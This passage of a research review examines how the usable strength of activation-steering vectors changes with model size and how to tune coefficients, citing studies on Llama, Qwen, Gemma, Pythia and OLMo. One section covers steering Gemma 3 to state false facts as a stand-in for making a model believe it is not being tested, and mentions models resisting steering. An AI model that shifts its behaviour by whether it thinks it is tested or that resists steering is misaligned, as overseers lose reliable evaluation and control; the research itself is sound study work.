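The Llama 2 and Llama 3 studies may have observed the same thing. If a curve is stretched threefold along the coefficient axis, a coefficient of 1 on its rising part produces about a third of the original effect. In the fit by Ali and colleagues, the effect in the 70B model is 39% of the effect in the 7B model. The conclusion that larger models are harder to steer, which comes from testing one coefficient, is therefore compatible with the conclusion from testing many coefficients that larger models reach the same peak at higher ones.

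The usable range does not seem to stretch with model size by a simple rule. Steering refusal has only 44% as much effect in Llama 2 13B as in the 7B model, so almost all of the drop between 7B and 70B has happened by 13B. But across the seven behaviors that Panickssery and colleagues tested, positive steering was about equally effective at 7B and 13B. Multiplying a coefficient by a function of parameter count would therefore be unreliable even within Llama 2.

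Whether the upper limit of the usable range is higher in larger models depends on the measure of quality. At equal raw coefficients, Llama 3 70B does better than Llama 3 8B on coherence but worse on MMLU. When Aparin and Gaintseva matched the steering angle instead, strong steering raised perplexity more in Llama 3.1 70B than it did on average across their seven models. This counts against a general rule that larger models are more robust.

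A 70B Llama model can clearly be steered, and its best coefficient may be several times higher than a small model's. It is not yet known whether its usable range is wider, narrower or the same. Hao and colleagues' design could come close to answering this if it also included the lengths of the steering vector and the residual stream at the steered layers, and an MMLU score at every coefficient in the sweep.

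## Model size in Qwen, Gemma and Pythia

The Llama studies each compared only two or three sizes, so one unusual model could create or hide a trend. Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Pythia offer more sizes, but results for these and other families differ on whether larger models are easier or harder to steer. Much of the difference comes from what the studies measured. Some applied the same coefficient to every model, others searched for the best strength in each one, and only one small experiment seems to have looked for both the lowest and highest usable strengths.

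### The same Qwen3 models, measured three ways

Wu and colleagues tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they steered toward simple concepts such as Paris. They built each vector by averaging the residual stream over a few sentences about the concept and subtracting its average over neutral sentences. They then added the vector while the model read neutral prompts and measured how much more likely words related to the concept became.

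They first used a common method, leaving the vectors at their natural length, using one coefficient and one layer for every model, and recording the probability of the target word's first token. The measured effect rose steadily from Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3 14B, which made larger models seem easier to steer.

However, the same coefficient did not push the five models equally hard, because the raw vector's share of the residual stream's length (12% to 27%) had no clear link to model size. Wu and colleagues therefore set the relative strength η directly. They also replaced the first-token probability with a contrast:

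$$\text{effect} = \Delta\left[\log p(\text{target words}) - \log p(\text{control words})\right]$$

Here Δ is the change from the unsteered model. For Paris, the control words relate to Tokyo, so a vector that only makes the model mention cities in general scores close to zero.

With these changes, one fixed setting gave the opposite impression. Wu and colleagues steered every model at η = 1, two-thirds of the way through its layers. A concept passed if its vector favored the target words, the control concept's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did not have the same effect. The share of concepts that passed fell unevenly as model size increased. The shares are consistent with a set of only eight concepts, each worth 12.5 percentage points.

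Finally, they chose a layer and strength for each model. They divided 24 concepts into four groups, found the combination with the largest average effect on three groups, and tested it on the fourth. They repeated this so that each group served once as the test group.

| Model | Concepts passing, fixed setting | Concepts passing, chosen setting | Average effect, chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
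| Qwen3 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

At the chosen settings, neither measure rises or falls steadily with model size. The same five models showed an apparent rise, an apparent decline or no clear trend, depending on the method.

The search covered only three layers, and every model did best at the deepest one, so a later layer might have worked better in some models.

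### How flat is the trend?

At the chosen settings, the effect grew by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. There are about 4.5 doublings between 0.6B and 14B, so this slope would add about 1.4 to an effect that averages 12, and the top of the interval would add about 3.3. By this estimate, any change with size is moderate at most.

The interval is too narrow to support that conclusion, though. Wu and colleagues calculated it by resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it shows how much the slope might change with different concepts but not with different models. The effect varies a lot between models, and is 2.5 times as large in the 1.7B model as in the 4B model. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives nearly the same slope, but its 95% interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3, which includes both a steep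 decline and a steep rise.

Wu and colleagues also tested which choice had caused the original rise. They kept the contrast measure and the 24 concepts, and tried each combination of raw or relative strength with a fixed or chosen setting. None of the four slopes was statistically significant. With raw strength and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62). With relative strength and a chosen setting, it was +0.31 again, but the interval was −2.87 to +4.05.

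The paper attributes the wider intervals in this test to using three prompts per concept instead of six. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most, and the interval here is about eight times as wide as in the main analysis.

They conclude that the rise disappears when the raw units, the first-token measure or the fixed setting is corrected, even if the other two are kept. The evidence is weak for changing the measure alone, because that interval barely includes zero. Their case against raw units is stronger because it relies on the measured lengths, not on a significance test. They acknowledge that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

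### Larger models, and strengths that may break the text

For the five models with at least 24 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues searched only two layers and three strengths. Steering still had a clear effect in all five. The table shows the average effects, with 95% intervals for the larger models.

| Family | Models up to 14B | Models from 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B: 11.0; 3B: 13.1; 8B: 11.0 | 70B: 4.5 (3.0 to 6.1) |
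| Mistral | 8B: 7.0 | 24B: 5.5 (4.5 to 6.4) |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 21.0 | 27B: 22.9 (18.5 to 27.1) |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B: 6.9 to 17.2 | 32B: 4.9 (2.7 to 7.2) |
| Qwen2.5 | not tested | 72B: 7.1 (6.0 to 8.3) |
| Phi | 3.8B: 29.4; 14B: 17.8 | not tested |

The effects in Llama 70B and Qwen3 32B are smaller than in any smaller model of the same family. The coarser search may explain some of this, because it tried fewer settings and could have missed a good one. Gemma 2 27B went through the same search and had the second-largest effect of all 17 models, so a coarse search does not always lead to a small effect. Storing the weights of Qwen3 32B in 8 bits instead of 16 made little difference: the effects in the two versions were 4.9 and 4.3.

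Model family and the concept being steered seem to matter at least as much as model size. The effect in Gemma 2 27B is five times the effect in Llama 3.1 70B. In Qwen3 8B, the average was 20.4 for objects such as a piano and 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom.

None of these effects measures how much steering can change a model while it still writes fluently. In one free-text example, Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a short everyday story. At η = 0.2, the Paris vector moved the story to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower, and the text stayed fluent. At η = 0.35, the model mostly repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France".

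The search for the best setting started at η = 0.25 in models up to 14B and at 0.5 in larger ones. If the example is typical, the text would have collapsed at most or all of the strengths tested. The effect measure can't detect such a collapse, because it only compares the probabilities of listed words. The effects are also large enough to suggest very strong steering. If the logarithms are natural, an effect of 12 means that steering multiplied the odds of the target words over the control words by more than 100,000.

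The audit therefore compares how far a vector can shift word preferences at its best setting. It doesn't compare the limits of the usable range, and its best settings may lie outside that range.

### The same vectors across five sizes of Pythia

EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so they differ in fewer ways than most models of different sizes. Billa tested 23 of the two-way concepts, such as Europe versus Asia, in five Pythia models, using each vector at its natural length with a coefficient of 1.

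| Measure | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average gain in target probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Correlation between A_lin and gain | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Billa counts a concept as steerable if its A_lin, which measures how often the output layer can already decode the answer, exceeds 0.1 at some layer. The number of steerable concepts rises from 5 to 9 with model size, but this is only indirect evidence that larger models are easier to steer, because the count does not measure responses to steering. In the 160M model, A_lin predicted the actual gains from steering only moderately well.

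Billa describes an increase in measured gain of about 3.4 times from the smallest model to the largest, but all of that increase had happened by 410M. The 410M model has the highest average gain of the five, and there is no net increase from there to the 6.9B model, which is 17 times larger.

A_lin also depends on whether the model can answer the prompts correctly. In Gemma 2 2B, its best value for the five broader groups of tasks was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that the model answered correctly, but at most 0.17 on the others. Larger Pythia models probably complete more of these prompts correctly, which would raise the count of steerable concepts even if steering worked no better.

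The gains share a weakness with the rising trend in Qwen3, since Billa did not match relative strength between models.

### Behavioral styles at the best strength

Liu and colleagues searched for the best layer and coefficients in each model while limiting unreadable and repetitive answers, so their results are more relevant to usable steering than the audit's. They then tested 20 behavioral styles in first-person decisions, everyday advice, advice about tasks, and tasks the model did itself. The range below is the difference between the two selected coefficients in how often the model chose one style over its opposite.

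| Model | Original vector length | Selected coefficients | Coefficients divided by length | Range, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.7 | −20 and 40 | −2.06 and 4.11 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.3 | −40 and 60 | −2.62 and 3.93 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.2 | −100 and 150 | −2.31 and 3.47 | 78.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.5 | −40 and 60 | −1.40 and 2.11 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.2 | −140 and 160 | −2.79 and 3.19 | 78.5 |
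| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | −2 and 3 | −1.59 and 2.39 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | −5 and 5 | −2.21 and 2.21 | 68.1 |

The selected coefficients grow with model size in all three families. In Qwen2.5, the positive coefficient is nearly four times as large at 32B as at 7B. The natural difference between the two styles' activations is about 4.5 times as long, so the coefficient decreases slightly relative to that difference. The increase in the raw coefficient is therefore not evidence that Qwen2.5 becomes much harder to steer as it grows.

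The ranges show no common trend with model size either. Gemma gains about 17 points from 2B to 9B, Qwen gains 7 and then loses 4, and Llama barely changes. The models start from similar rates, between 17% and 26%, so different starting points are unlikely to explain Gemma's gain. In Qwen2.5, the best layer is deeper in larger models, at 41%, 45% and then 51% of the way through, so one relative depth would not have suited all three sizes equally well.

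The selected coefficients met the limits on unreadable and repetitive answers, so by this measure the upper edge is at least that high. For positive steering, the upper edge is at least 2.1 original vector lengths in Gemma 2 2B and 3.2 in Gemma 2 9B. The two Llama values differ by less than one step of the sweep. In Qwen2.5 32B, the sweep ended at the selected value, so its true limit could be higher than those of the two smaller Qwen models. We can't calculate the width of any of these windows without the lower edges, but the selected coefficients give no sign that larger models fail at a lower strength.

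### Gemma 2 under four steering methods

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B on nine goals, including anger, praise, French and weddings. The models continued the words "I think" for 33 tokens, 100 times per goal. A judge model graded each text for behavior and coherence, and Soo and colleagues rescaled both grades to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them.

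They tested CAA and three methods that use a sparse autoencoder. The simplest adds the direction of a single feature. SAE-TS computes a vector meant to activate one feature with few side effects. Their own method, FGAA, selects several features by comparing examples with and without the behavior, then computes a vector meant to activate them.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Goals with a higher score in 9B |
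|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 0.220 | 0.273 | 9 of 9 |
| Single feature | 0.140 | 0.227 | 8 of 9 |
| SAE-TS | 0.365 | 0.347 | 3 of 9 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 | 2 of 9 |

Whether a larger model is easier to steer depends on the method, even for the same two models and the same goals. With CAA, the larger model is easier to steer toward all nine goals, but with FGAA, the smaller model does better on seven of them.

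The comparison probably puts the 9B model at a disadvantage. Soo and colleagues steered both models at layer 12 because the tools they needed were publicly available only for that layer. Layer 12 is 46% of the way through the 2B model but only 29% of the way through the 9B model. Liu and colleagues selected layer 11 for the 2B model and layer 20 for the 9B model, although they steered different behaviors. At a better layer, the 9B model's advantage with CAA might grow, and its disadvantage with FGAA might disappear.

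Soo and colleagues measured damage to general abilities only in the 2B model, so we can't tell from their results whether the upper edge of the usable range changes with model size. In that model, perplexity began to rise noticeably at a strength of about 40 with all four methods. Since every vector had the same length, this supports the idea that the size of the intervention largely determines when damage begins. MMLU scores stayed close to normal below 50 and then fell sharply. In their example for love, the best strength in the 2B model was 80. A strength can therefore score well on behavior and coherence even if a limit on benchmark losses would exclude it.

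### Hundreds of concepts, and a result in the other direction

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim that size helps, in *Aggregate and conquer*, later renamed *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. At each layer, they train a nonlinear classifier to detect a concept and find the direction in the activations to which the classifier is most sensitive. They then add these directions at all layers at once. In a UC San Diego news release, the researchers write that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". They could not test closed commercial models.

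This result also reflects performance at the best strength. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* uses the same benchmark of 512 concepts, covering fears, fields of expertise, personas, moods and favorite places, and the same scoring, which keeps the best score for each question across coefficients. Larger models could therefore score higher and still have narrower usable ranges.

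Newer models often have better training data and more extensive training, so comparing "newer and larger" models with older, smaller ones can't show that size alone caused the improvement.

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) finds the opposite in OLMo, a family of open models. It compares a 7B and a 32B model, both steered to produce training examples for safety classifiers, across 16 combinations of dataset and method. The main score combines steering success, coherence and text diversity. The 7B model scores significantly better in 8 combinations and the 32B model in 2, with no clear winner in the other 6.

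Average success also falls when it is scored alone, so the larger model's lower scores are not due only to worse or less varied text. With just two models, the study can't separate the effect of size from other differences between them, but it does show that larger models don't always have a high success rate at the best strength.

### A shrinking window in Gemma 3

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026), a forum post, describes the one experiment that compared both edges of the usable range across model sizes. The experiment tested whether steering could make Gemma 3 models state something false. One question was what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon, and the steering vector was meant to make the model say "owl".

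The vector came from a single pair of sentences, one calling the caracara an owl and the other calling it a hawk. The experimenter subtracted the activations at "hawk" from those at "owl" and tested the vector at a range of strengths, measuring the share of answers that contained "owl" and the loss on five simple Python tasks at each one. The usable window was the range of strengths where the model gave the wrong answer but could still write code.

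The window shrank as the models grew, and the larger ones had none because they became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. The experimenter then tried two more questions in the three smallest models, using one vector that contrasted Sydney with Canberra and another that contrasted Venus with Mercury. The window was again narrower in larger models, but it was wider for the question about planets than for the others.

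A difference in units can't explain this result, because changing a vector's length moves both edges of the window together. In this respect, the small experiment is better evidence about windows than many larger studies.

Its other measurements are crude. With five coding tasks, one extra failure lowers the score by 20 points, so the upper edge is very imprecise. Each vector came from one pair of words, so noise probably narrowed the windows. The caracara vector contrasted two wrong answers, so it did not directly push the model away from "falcon". The experimenter was surprised at how poorly steering worked and suggested that inexperience might be part of the reason.

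### Why a false fact may be a special case

In the comments on the post, the experimenter suggested that larger models recall facts through stronger, more redundant circuits spread over more layers, which would be hard to override with a vector added at one point. Another commenter pointed to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a disturbance.

Differences in the models' initial certainty could produce the same pattern without any resistance to steering. If a larger model is more certain that a caracara is a falcon, "owl" starts at a lower probability and needs a larger log-odds shift, as exact wording does. This raises the lower edge of the window, so the window can disappear even if the text breaks down at the same relative strength in both models. Comparing the models' unsteered log-odds would be an easy test.

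These explanations apply to facts that larger models have learned better. They give no reason to expect a narrower window for a cheerful tone, because a cheerful answer doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. Having learned more might even help when the goal is to bring up a concept, since a vector can only promote a concept the model already represents. This could partly explain why steering toward topics improves with size in some studies while steering toward false facts gets harder.

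The experimenter steered toward false facts as a stand-in for steering a model to believe that nobody is testing it. The post acknowledges that overriding a clear, well-known fact may do more harm than changing a vague guess about whether a conversation is a test. The result might therefore overstate how hard it is to steer a model's belief about being tested.

Other commenters blamed the vector. One called the method the simplest form of steering and suggested that larger models may arrange concepts in more complex shapes, so adding a straight vector pushes activations outside their normal range. The experimenter agreed that better methods might work but said steering would then depend on finding new methods as models improve.

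Another commenter recommended steering at more layers and testing more varied questions. They had steered Gemma 3 models from 270M to 12B with a method that works through the model's weights, and saw no clear point at which it stopped working. That is encouraging for steering in general, but it doesn't show that a vector added to the residual stream would keep its usable range of strengths.

The post also cites the restarts in Llama 3.3 70B as a warning sign, although AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* calls the link between restarts and model size preliminary.

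### Results sorted by what they measured

Steering can have a larger effect in one model than in another but work over a narrower range of strengths. For example, it might gain at most 20 points in a small model but work anywhere from η = 0.1 to 0.4, while gaining 40 points in a large model only between 0.25 and 0.3. Which model appears easier to steer would then depend on whether we compare the largest gains or the widths of the ranges. At a fixed strength of 0.15, steering would work only in the small model.

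| What the study measured | Models | Change with size |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at one raw coefficient, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Rises |
| Effect at one raw coefficient, Billa | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Rises up to 410M, then no clear trend |
| Effect at one raw coefficient, Ali and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Falls |
| Effect at the best strength, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | No clear trend |
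| Effect at the best strength, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | Rises in Gemma 2, little change in the others |
| Effect at the best strength, Beaglehole and colleagues | Several open models | Rises, but newer models are included |
| Behavior and coherence combined, Soo and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Rises with CAA, falls with FGAA |
| Success, coherence and diversity combined, *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* | OLMo, 7B and 32B | Falls |
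| Width of the window, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* | Gemma 3 | Shrinks for false facts |

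## Setting the coefficient for a new behavior or model

Someone steering a new behavior or model can reuse some earlier results but has to measure the coefficient again, even in relative units. Concepts that steer well in one model tend to steer well in others, and within a model family, the direction and its approximate depth can carry over too. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that read images as well as text, selects the layers once, from results averaged over models and datasets, but tunes the coefficient separately for each model, dataset and kind of vector.

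### Screening concepts on a small model

A low-compute test on a small model can rule out some concepts before anyone builds vectors for a large one. Billa calculated A_lin, which measures how often the output layer can already decode the right answer, in Qwen2.5 1.5B. The concepts' highest scores correlated with their steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B (rank correlation 0.85) and Qwen2.5 7B (0.88). For other pairs of models, the correlation was as low as 0.64.

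Billa expects steering to have a negligible effect if A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer, and to be viable if it exceeds 0.1 in at least one. The lower threshold is more useful, because a score below it is a good reason to drop a concept, while a high score only justifies testing. In Gemma 2 2B, the eight concepts that scored below 0.05 and had their effect measured gained no more than 0.008 in target probability. The twelve concepts above 0.1 gained between 0.006 and 0.198, and five of them gained less than 0.04.

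If steering is weak despite a high score, Billa suggests checking whether the target answer has fewer than ten example prompts, whether there are too many possible answers, and whether probability is split between near-synonyms.

The experimenter can also use the same scores to choose a layer. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin achieved at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect in four of five task groups. For geography, A_lin was highest at the last layer, where steering did almost nothing, but excluding that layer fixed the problem. All of this applies to single-token answers. For sycophancy or tone, the experimenter still needs to try steering at different layers.

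### Moving a direction between models

Two models usually have residual streams of different sizes, so a vector from one doesn't fit the other. The usual solution is to run the same text through both models and fit a matrix M and an offset b that predict model B's activations from model A's. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels:

$$(M h_1 + b) - (M h_2 + b) = M(h_1 - h_2)$$

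*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore maps the vector with M alone and rescales the result to length 1. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps CAA vectors from small models to larger ones using both M and the offset. Including the offset could add a component unrelated to the behavior.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) makes the largest jump in model size. Vitenko built a direction in Qwen3 1.7B that makes the model check its own reasoning less often, then mapped it into three larger Qwen3 models at the same relative depth, about 70%. Vitenko computed each map from about 46,700 token positions. The steering formula multiplies the coefficient by the length of the residual stream vector at each steered token, so the coefficient is already a relative strength η.

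Vitenko tuned the steering strength η separately for each larger model. A strength qualified if accuracy on development questions fell by at most 1 point and the share of answers that reached the length limit at most doubled. Vitenko then chose the qualifying strength whose token savings were closest to the small model's. The table shows the results on 400 new MATH questions and 128 harder competition problems.

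| Model | η | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Accuracy change, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The direction worked in all four models, but the chosen η varied by a factor of two and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Since Vitenko aimed for a similar saving in each model, the differences probably reflect how the models respond to steering. The margin for error was also limited, as the largest model reached the length limit in 39% of its answers to the competition problems at η = 2.

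An η near 1 is far above the strengths that broke the text in other experiments. It is probably usable here because Vitenko steers only at paragraph breaks, which are about 3% to 5% of tokens. An η tuned for steering a few tokens is therefore a bad guide to the η needed for steering every token.

Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the maps alone did not cause the token savings. Vitenko also built the direction directly in the 8B model by the original method. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.958 with the mapped one and saved the same share of tokens on development questions, so the transfer lost little.

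Other transfers have been less consistent. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that control the language of an answer from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, which worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Vectors may transfer without a map between versions of one model that have the same shape. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve math performance and swapped them between base, instruction-tuned and math versions of Qwen2.5, and between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Most swaps kept a meaningful part of the gain.

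For ordinary CAA, building a new vector from a few hundred pairs is usually easier than fitting a map to transfer an existing one. Transfer makes more sense when the original direction was hard to produce, like Vitenko's, which required training two additional networks.

### Choosing the first range

A range of coefficients copied from another model may contain no usable value. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) searches from 0.2 to 8 in Qwen models but from 0.05 to 2 in Llama models because their activations differ in length. The gap is larger in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026), which combines several vectors, each rescaled to length 1, using coefficients of 30 and 58 at two layers of Qwen2.5 7B but 4 and 8 at the same layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

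Subbiah and colleagues set all four values by doubling the average natural length of the vectors at that layer. So the natural length gives a reasonable first guess, though not a final setting.

Relative strength is a better basis for the first sweep. When the vector is added at every generated token, a sweep at η = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 in both directions would cover most of the useful settings described so far. The experimenter measures r and m in the new model and converts each η to a coefficient with α = ηr/m. If the behavior has not appeared by η = 0.8 and the text is still coherent, the sweep should continue to higher values.

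### Narrowing the range

The upper edge takes few tests to find if quality falls steadily as the coefficient rises. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search that starts with the range from 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. If the text's coherence is above the target, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Ten halvings shrink the range to less than 0.01. That precision is mostly illusory with few prompts, because one noisy score near the target can send the search into the wrong half.

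Subbiah and colleagues search for the best setting instead. For each of 36 writing traits, they take these steps:

1. Test whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20, with five questions per setting.
2. Keep the setting with the strongest trait among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100.
3. At that layer, test steps of 0.1 up to 0.5 on either side, and choose again by the same rule.

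The search stops early if a setting scores at least 90 for the trait and meets the coherence limit. Otherwise it tests 20 settings and needs only 100 answers per trait.

Five questions are too few for the second stage. If coherence varies between answers with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to distinguish a coherence score of 75 from 70, or a coefficient of 2.3 from 2.4. Even at their tuned settings, some traits barely appeared or came with incoherent text. It would be better to test fewer, more widely spaced coefficients and use more questions for each.

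The questions used for tuning should also come from the intended task. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their settings on short general questions, then applied them to summaries and emails. Many traits became much weaker, including writing in the second person and using headers, while the style of a tweet became stronger.

The largest effect is not always the right goal. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the coefficient that brings a model's answers closest to survey results from a target country, so a larger coefficient can overshoot. Whatever the goal, the selection rule needs to exclude settings that degrade the model too much. *Playing Devil's Advocate* selects the coefficient whose effect differs most from that of random vectors, but it flags degraded settings separately, so its rule can select one of them.

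### Predicting the outcome from a few tokens

Most of the cost of a sweep comes from writing and judging full answers. Fan and colleagues reduce it with SteerBoost, which predicts whether an answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered from its first six tokens or fewer. The steered model writes these tokens, and then the unsteered model reads the same tokens. Any difference between their residual streams must come from the steering. At several tokens and layers, SteerBoost measures:

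- how closely the steered stream points along the steering vector,
- how far steering has moved the stream,
- how much of its original direction the stream keeps,
- how closely the movement itself points along the steering vector.

It also includes how these measures change from token to token, the vector's length, and the coefficient. A set of decision trees uses these inputs to estimate the probability of each outcome. The first two tokens provide over 75% of the predictive information for difference-in-means vectors, according to the trees' importance scores.

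Fan and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the accuracy of the predictions over the three outcomes so that a common outcome cannot hide failures on a rare one. For difference-in-means vectors, macro-F1 was about 0.80 on new prompts for known concepts. They report about 0.72 on 30 new concepts, although their detailed results range from 0.69 to 0.72. SteerBoost recognized 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but mistook 20% to 37% of successful answers for under-steered ones, so it should be better at finding the upper end of the usable range than the lower end.

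SteerBoost ranks all 45 candidate strengths for a prompt by their predicted chance of success. The model then writes full answers at up to 20 of them, stopping when the judge accepts one. This achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, with about 11% of the generated tokens. SteerBoost used about 40% as many tokens as a simpler search that starts with the weakest strength and stops at the first success.

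The 98% figure allows up to 20 attempts per prompt, so it doesn't mean the first prediction is usually right. The method picks a different strength for each prompt. Someone who needs one fixed coefficient could average the predicted chances over many prompts, but Fan and colleagues did not test this.

Training the predictor also takes a lot of compute. The data include about 337,500 answers per model for difference-in-means vectors alone. The study covered three small models and did not test whether a predictor trained on one works on another. For a single behavior in a new model, an ordinary sweep takes less compute.

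### Testing the frozen setting

A search favors settings that happen to score well on the questions used to choose them. The final test therefore needs new questions, with the layer and coefficient kept fixed. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* builds a preliminary vector from 180 examples, chooses the coefficient on another 120 and keeps the test set separate. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, 12% to 15% of the test questions were also used for tuning, which could slightly inflate the results.

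Raj found that, across 109 nonzero settings, gains on the selection questions had a rank correlation of 0.945 with gains on new questions. The average gain was 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the new ones. Behavioral effects on two-option questions were therefore very reliable.

Protection of the benchmarks was much less so. The table shows how many settings passed the behavior and benchmark tests on new questions.

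| Capability budget | Nonzero settings | Survived both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

With a 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioral effect, but only 9 passed the benchmark test. Sampling error probably explains many of these failures, and a setting that barely passed the first time is likely to fail when the sampling error is less favorable. This is a good reason to choose a coefficient inside the window instead of at its upper edge.

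Settings that pass the protected benchmarks can also still harm performance on other tasks. At the settings chosen with a 3-point budget, scores on GSM8K math problems fell by an average of 10.24 points, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, rose by an average of 6.63%. Only 14 of the 56 settings had a clear loss on GSM8K, but with so few problems, even a 10-point loss at one setting can be hard to distinguish from chance. The average is better evidence, although every setting used the same problems.

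The damage can also go unnoticed on easy questions. In Vitenko's 1.7B model, steering lowered the score by 0.8 points on the full GSM8K test but by 7.0 points on competition problems, where the model also switched into Chinese in 37% of answers. The final test should include the hardest tasks that the steered model will do.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an experimenter wants an 8-billion-parameter model to admit uncertainty more often. Before steering, they set three requirements. The share of answers that admit uncertainty must rise by at least 20 points, at most 2% of answers may be broken (incoherent, endless or in the wrong language), and the capability margin must be no worse than −3 points.

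They build a vector from 300 pairs and choose a layer. There, the residual stream has a typical length of 40 and the vector has a length of 4, so each unit of α adds 0.1 to η. A first sweep on 50 prompts gives these results:

| α | η | Gain, points | Broken answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 12 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 38 | 6% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 74% |

None of the coefficients tested so far is usable, because 2 is too weak and 4 breaks too many answers. The usable range could still lie between them, so the experimenter tests that range on 200 prompts and also runs the benchmarks.

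| α | Gain, points | Broken answers | Capability margin | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 14 | 0% | −1.1 | No |
| 2.4 | 21 | 0.5% | −1.5 | Yes |
| 2.8 | 28 | 0.5% | −1.9 | Yes |
| 3.4 | 35 | 1.5% | −2.8 | Yes |
| 4.0 | 40 | 8% | −5.5 | No |

The tested window runs from 2.4 to 3.4, so the upper edge is about 1.4 times the lower one. A coefficient of 3.4 produces a larger gain than 2.8 but barely meets two of the limits, so the experimenter chooses 2.8. Ten random vectors of the same length produce an average gain of 1 point, so the effect comes from the steering vector's direction.

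The experimenter freezes the layer and coefficient and tests them on 300 new prompts and new benchmark questions. The gain is 26 points, 1% of answers are broken, and the capability margin is −2.3. There is no clear loss on a separate set of difficult math problems. They accept α = 2.8 for this model, layer and vector.

If the new margin had been −3.4, they would have rejected the setting. They could then have tried 2.4 but would have needed a third set of questions, because the second set would have influenced the choice.

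### Signs that no window exists

The clearest sign is an edge ratio below 1 in a fine sweep. The experimenter above would have found such a ratio if 5% of answers had been broken at α = 2 and the gain had reached 20 points only at α = 3. Another sign is a search that keeps returning zero or the smallest coefficient allowed.

Other failures point to a problem with the vector. Both signs of the coefficient may move the score in the same direction, random vectors may work as well as the real one, or steering may reduce the behavior on many prompts. More example pairs, a different layer or a vector trained by another method might help, but each of these changes requires a new sweep.
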